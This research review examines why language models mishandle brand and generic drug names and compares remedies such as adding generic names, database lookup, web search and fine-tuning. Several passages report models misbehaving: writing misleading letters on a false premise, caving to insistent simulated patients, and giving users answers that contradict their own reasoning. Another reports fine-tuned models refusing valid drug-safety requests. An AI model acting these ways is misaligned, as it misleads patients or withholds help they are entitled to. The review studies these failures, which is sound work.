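Researchers can look for contamination by searching a training corpus for short sequences of tokens from each question, as RABBITS did. A single match is weak evidence when the question is long, so the share of sequences that match and the length of the longest match are better measures. Checking whether the right answer appears in the same document also helps. Searching for newly written questions of the same length, which can't be in the corpus, shows how many matches are stock phrases.

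Such a search misses reworded and translated copies, and pages that teach the answer without quoting the question. It can't cover material that a developer added in later training or never published. A match also doesn't prove that the model memorized the question.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorization without using the training text. They showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, but they were no less accurate on the rest. This suggests that their scores don't come mainly from memorized questions. The test is imprecise, because a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, and it may fail to reconstruct a question it has seen. The most reliable control is a set of new questions, like those that Gao and colleagues wrote about drugs approved in 2024.

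### Telling the kinds of failure apart

The separate tests in step 4 help distinguish missing facts, facts the model has learned but doesn't use, and false associations. For the lisinopril question, the tester would ask which generic drug Zestril is, and whether lisinopril can cause a dry cough. Each question needs a new conversation so that one answer can't reveal another. A model has a 25% chance of guessing a name correctly from four options, but only a 1.6% chance of doing so three times in a row.

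| Pattern of answers | Most likely cause | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong with both names, with answers that vary between runs | The model lacks the fact | State the fact in the prompt |
| Right with the generic name, wrong with the brand name, fails the name test | The model doesn't know the brand name | Write "Zestril (lisinopril)" |
| Right with the generic name, wrong with the brand name, passes the name test | The model knows the name but doesn't use it here | Ask it to identify the drug before answering |
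| The same wrong answer with every name and wording | The model has learned a false association | Ask about similar drugs |

The further checks test each explanation. If adding the generic name, as in "Zestril (lisinopril)", restores the right answer, the brand name caused the error. If a model confuses antazoline's properties with naphazoline's however the question is worded, supplying both names of antazoline probably won't help.

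A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for these tests. Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models, and many remained overconfident even when their answers were unstable or often wrong.

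## What reduces these failures?

Looking drugs up in a reliable database almost eliminated the difference in results between brand and generic names in one test. In another, telling models that they could reject a flawed request greatly reduced false statements about drugs. Researchers have tried most other remedies only on related problems, such as chemical notation or questions about X-rays. Some remedies cause new errors. Web search raised GPT-4o's accuracy on drug interactions from 54.7% to 69.2%, but it also made the model report interactions where there were none.

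| Remedy | Failure it should repair | Closest test | Same failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the generic name to the prompt | The model doesn't connect a brand name with what it knows | Chemical notation | No |
| Look the drug up in a database | The same, and missing facts | Brand and generic versions of the same questions | Yes |
| Search the web | Missing facts | Lists of medicines with and without interactions | Yes |
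| Train on varied wording | Answers change after a paraphrase | Questions about chest X-rays | Yes, but with images |
| Train on varied drug names | Answers change after a name swap | Chemical notation | No |
| Reason step by step | The model has a fact but doesn't use it | Facts from Wikipedia | Yes, but not medical |
| Let the model reject a request | The model goes along with a false premise | Requests that treat one drug as two | Yes |

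### Adding the generic name

Name normalization means giving the model a drug's generic name along with the name the user typed. For the question about Zestril and a dry cough, a program would:

1. detect that "Zestril" is a drug name
2. look it up in a database such as RxNorm and find its ingredient, lisinopril
3. change the prompt to "Zestril (lisinopril)".

Replacing "Zestril" with "lisinopril" means the model doesn't have to link the brand name to the drug, and the -pril ending gives it a clue to the drug's class. This doesn't help if the model hasn't learned that lisinopril causes a cough.

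The closest test of the third step used chemical notation instead of brand names. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, asked models what 896 approved drugs treat, giving each drug's ordinary name, its SMILES string, or both. A SMILES string is a line of symbols that describes the molecule, such as CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O for aspirin. Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly for 37.8% of the drugs by name, 1.2% by SMILES and 37.6% with both. Across six models, adding the name to the SMILES string recovered 92–99% of the accuracy lost by using SMILES alone.

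ChemDFM-14B, a chemistry model, could name 62 drugs from their SMILES strings. It correctly identified what 40.3% of these drugs treat when given their names, but only 3.2% when given their SMILES strings. Similarly, a model that can match the brand name Zestril to lisinopril may still benefit from seeing both names.

A wrong drug name harms a model's answers as much as the correct name improves them. When Saadi and Wang paired one drug's SMILES with another drug's name, ChemDFM-14B identified the molecule as the wrongly named drug in 85.5% of cases. The models rarely detected the conflict if the two molecules were similar. An error in the first two steps can therefore lead directly to a wrong answer.

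Such errors are common in clinic notes. In *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026), the detection step found 71% of the drug mentions, and 39% of what it flagged matched nothing in the reference. When given the correct mentions, exact matching with tidied spelling produced the right standard name for 86.7% of them. If the two steps failed independently, about 62% of mentions would get the right name. The clinic's own list of aliases improved the mapping, but a method based on public RxNorm synonyms did worse, at 65–74%.

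Accepting more misspellings helps a drug-name lookup find more drugs but makes it more likely to confuse them. The lookup table in *MixRx* (2026) handled every synonym in its source database but no misspellings. When it accepted partial matches, it handled 20% of misspellings. *Digital Medicines Information at National Scale* (2026) describes Sri Lanka's national medicines search, which accepts names up to five edits away from the search term. An edit adds, removes or changes one letter. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine are three edits apart, so if a database included hydralazine but not hydroxyzine, a correctly spelled search for hydroxyzine could return hydralazine. A person might notice this error in a list of search results, but not if a program added the name to a prompt without showing it to them.

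A language model can do the mapping instead, but it makes its own errors. In *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026), MedGemma-4B found more antibiotics in hospital records than pattern-matching rules did (158 versus 141), but fewer vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure (11 versus 29). The researchers used the rules to check every classification the model made. Mo and colleagues found that models often treat an invented drug as an alias of a real one, so a model that does the mapping could map a non-existent drug to a real ingredient.

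Combination products cause a different problem if the program keeps only the first ingredient. Suppose someone asks whether a man who has trouble emptying his bladder can take Cobenfy, a schizophrenia drug that contains xanomeline and trospium. The prompt would read "Cobenfy (xanomeline)", and the model may fail to account for trospium, which can make it harder to urinate. A model that could already identify Cobenfy could do worse with this addition than without it.

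The program should therefore list every ingredient. If a name refers to several products, as Medzole does in India, the program should ask the user which one they have. The medicine-counselling system in *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) often chose the first match when there were several. Its developers added a tool that returns the closest matches and told the system to ask a follow-up question. But its answers got worse with these and other added tasks.

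Adding the generic name is also safer than replacing the brand name with it, because a brand name can identify the form of a drug. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the generic name bupropion and asked for a prescription. It wrote 150 mg twice a day, which suits the sustained-release tablet but not the immediate-release one. The brand name Wellbutrin SR would have specified the sustained-release form.

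### Looking drugs up

A model with access to drug databases can look up a drug's other names and facts about it. Gao and colleagues built such a system, and it did about equally well with brand and generic names, while GPT-4o did worse with brand names.

To find out how much the databases contributed, the researchers replaced them with a language model that imitated their replies. The system's accuracy on the original questions fell from 93.8% to 72.7% with GPT-4o imitating the databases and to 68.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers did not repeat this experiment on the brand-name and generic-name versions. They had also trained the system on 378,027 examples, which may partly explain why its accuracy stayed steady across drug names.

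Reasoning did not fully replace looking things up. On 456 questions about choosing a treatment, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that writes out its reasoning, scored 7.5 points lower than the system when neither was given the answer options. Reasoning can't supply facts about a drug that regulators approved after the model's training ended.

### Web search and drug interactions

Web search can supply missing facts, but it can also lead a model to report problems that don't exist. In the summer of 2025, Henry and colleagues gave GPT-4o 83 lists of three to six medicines. According to Lexicomp, a reference tool, 59 lists contained one interacting pair and 24 contained none. The model had to name the pair or answer "No interaction". It answered each list five times without web search, and a version that could make one web search also answered each list five times.

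| Lexicomp's advice | Lists | Median score from memory | Median score with search | Right all five times from memory | Right all five times with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the patient | 30 | 0% | 100% | 7 | 19 |
| Consider changing treatment | 23 | 80% | 100% | 10 | 20 |
| Avoid the combination | 6 | 40% | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| No interaction | 24 | 100% | 40% | 15 | 2 |

Whether search helps overall depends on how common interactions are. Of the 59 lists with an interaction, GPT-4o got 18 right all five times without search and 43 with it. Of the 24 lists without an interaction, it got 15 right all five times without search and 2 with it. At these rates, search would lower the share of lists it got right every time if fewer than about 56% of lists contained an interaction. If only 20% did, that share would fall from 56% to 21%.

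Henry and colleagues suggest that the false alarms may reflect a tendency to agree with the user, since the prompt asked whether there was an interaction. The search results could also be responsible, because a search for several drugs and the word "interaction" will nearly always find something, including minor interactions that Lexicomp doesn't list. The two versions of GPT-4o may also have differed in ways other than web access. Searching a database that can return an empty result would probably cause fewer false alarms, but Henry and colleagues did not test this.

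### Finding the right passage

Retrieving passages from drug labels avoids unreliable websites, but the right passage can be hard to find. Xiong and colleagues tested search methods on questions that need one section of an FDA label. A keyword search ranked 56% of the needed passages first, while a method that compares meanings ranked 42% first. Combining the two methods put 58% first and 81% in the top ten. Keyword search depends on the exact words in the question, so adding a drug's other names before searching could help.

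Unclear names can also disrupt retrieval. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) tested models after rearranging patients' notes, leaving out details and using ambiguous abbreviations. The safety score fell by 9.4 points for a model with retrieval and by 6.9 for a model trained on preferred answers. Of the three changes, the abbreviations did the most damage to every system.

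A model can do worse with half a passage than with none. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma-4B on research questions to be answered yes, no or maybe. The model scored 45.8% with the full abstract and 34.5% without it. With only half the abstract, it scored 44.5% or 13.8%, depending on which half it saw.

The paper contradicts itself about which half of the passage was useful. Its discussion says the model needs the beginning, but its methods section describes the better condition as keeping the end. The second description fits the other results better, because the model scored 41.9% when given only the sentences on results and 28.9% when given only the background. A system that shortens passages should therefore check that it keeps the findings.

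Answering a patient's safety question requires a passage about the danger, but Rayeed and colleagues saw little improvement when they directed such questions to FDA labels. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* describes a program that would check every safety answer against the label before the user sees it, but the program is still a plan.

### Training on varied wording and names

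Adversarial training adds deliberately difficult examples to a model's training data. Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested it in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*. They used programs that find the words a model relies on most, then misspell them or replace them with similar words until the model's answer changes. These attacks lowered the scores of four small medical models, including BioBERT, by about 20 points. Training on a mixture of normal and altered text recovered 11.3 points and raised scores on normal text by 2.4 points. Unlike today's chatbots, these models needed separate training for each task.

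More recent studies train models to answer paraphrases consistently. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that 14.6% of MedGemma-4B's answers to yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays flipped when the question was paraphrased. Training only for consistency taught the model to give the same answer to every question. Training for consistency and accuracy together cut the flip rate by 69.6%.

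In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), similar training reduced flips from 74% to 13% on another set of X-rays. The researchers then set aside the 20% of questions the trained model was least certain about, which could be left to a doctor. On the rest, errors fell from 8.6% to 3.3% and flips from 12.1% to 5.7%. Models can be overconfident about unstable answers, so this approach needs checking for each model.

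Teaching a model a fact about a drug under one name doesn't necessarily teach it that fact under another. Saadi and Wang edited models to associate a drug's ordinary name with a new use, then asked about the drug by its SMILES string. In six of eight combinations of model and editing method, the edited models did not reliably apply the new fact to the SMILES string.

Training a model to link a drug's SMILES string to its name worked better. One copy of the model was given the string and the name, while a second was given only the string. Training adjusted the second copy until it predicted the same next words as the first, without being given any facts about the drug. This raised the number of facts ChemDFM-14B retrieved per drug from 0.05 to 0.87, close to the 1.01 it retrieved with the name in the prompt. A similar method might teach a model to treat Zestril as lisinopril. But each drug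 needed its own small set of extra parameters, and the researchers did not show that the training helps with other drugs.

Medical fine-tuning does not reliably make answers more consistent. The medically trained Llama-3-8B models lost more accuracy on brand names than the original model. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), no medical model had flip rates as low as those of two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B. However, training on hospital notes can teach a model the shorthand they contain, as it seems to have done for MeLLaMA.

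### Reasoning and voting

Step-by-step reasoning helps some models but harms others. Calderon and colleagues found that it more than halved the share of stored facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma-4B scored 47.6% on MedMCQA when it answered directly, but 41.9% when told to reason step by step. Reasoning corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 correct ones wrong. In one case, the model identified organophosphate poisoning and its antidote, atropine, but then chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

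Some of that loss may come from the test itself. The researchers stopped each response after 256 tokens and marked it wrong if their program couldn't find an answer in it, so some long explanations may have been cut off before the answer. MedGemma's developer also didn't train it mainly for reasoning. Neither study swapped drug names, so neither shows whether reasoning makes models more robust to brand names.

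Voting can cancel out some unstable answers. MedGemma-4B averaged 45.1% across different orderings of the answer options, and 49.0% when its most common answer over four orderings was used. But voting can't supply missing facts. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o scored 19.8% on a set of hard factual questions, and 16.3% when its most common result over several paraphrases was used. The paper also reports that having a model paraphrase the question for itself can recover some facts.

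Another simple option is to tell the model to say when it doesn't recognise a name. Like the warning against fabricated details, this may also make the model reject real drugs. Xiong and colleagues found that leading models declined about 99% of questions that a drug label couldn't answer, but also declined too many that the label could answer.

### Requests that treat one drug as two

A model may know that two names refer to the same drug and still write as if they didn't. In *When helpfulness backfires*, researchers asked five models to write persuasive letters claiming that a drug had new side effects and that people should take another instead. The two names given were the brand and generic names of the same medicine. A patient could also mistake two names for different drugs and ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol.

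The researchers chose 50 drugs, from very common to fairly rare in training text. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still wrote all 50 letters, and Llama-3-8B wrote 47. Llama-3-70B refused most often, but in fewer than half the cases.

The researchers then added two hints to the prompt, separately and together. The first was that the model could reject the request, and the second was to recall how the brand and generic names are related before answering. With only the first hint, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32, but the Llama models' responses hardly changed. With both hints, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each rejected 47 and explained that the drugs were the same. Llama-3-70B rejected 46 and GPT-4o-mini rejected 31. Llama-3-8B also rejected requests much more often, but in 33 cases it did not give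 the right reason.

The combined prompt gets the model to use knowledge it already has by pointing it to the relevant fact. But whoever writes the prompt has to know in advance that the relationship between the drug names is the problem, and the researchers acknowledge that this isn't practical for every possible false premise.

Fine-tuning removed the need for the hints. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B on 300 illogical requests, paired with the answers that larger models gave to the combined prompt. They then tested the two models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set:

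| Model | Rejected before training | Rejected after training | Rejected with the right reason before | Rejected with the right reason after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 100 | 5 | 79 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30 | 99 | 0 | 70 |

The improvement also carried over to requests about singers, writers and places with two names, and scores on ten general and medical tests hardly changed. However, the new caution also affected valid requests. Of 20 that the researchers wrote, including ten based on real FDA drug safety recalls, the trained GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and the trained Llama-3-8B with 12.

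The researchers conclude that the training did not cause over-rejection, because the models still mostly complied and gave reasons when they refused. But the models refused 5 and 8 of 20 valid requests, which is a substantial drawback even if the sample is small. A faulty batch of one company's product can be a good reason to switch to another version of the same drug, and a model that learns to reject every such request could block a genuine safety notice.

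These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are not always better at resisting pressure. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), GPT-5 gave in to simulated emergency patients in 17.3% of 75 encounters, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4.1 and 100% for Mistral Medium 3.1. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 still occasionally give in when users insist on a claim about a patient's record. Adjusting the internal activations of two small models made them about as resistant as models with more than 100 billion parameters.

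*When helpfulness backfires* expresses hope that reasoning before answering would help models resist false premises. But reasoning may not be enough when a user persists. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes general tests in which models reached the right answer in their written reasoning and then gave the user a wrong one.
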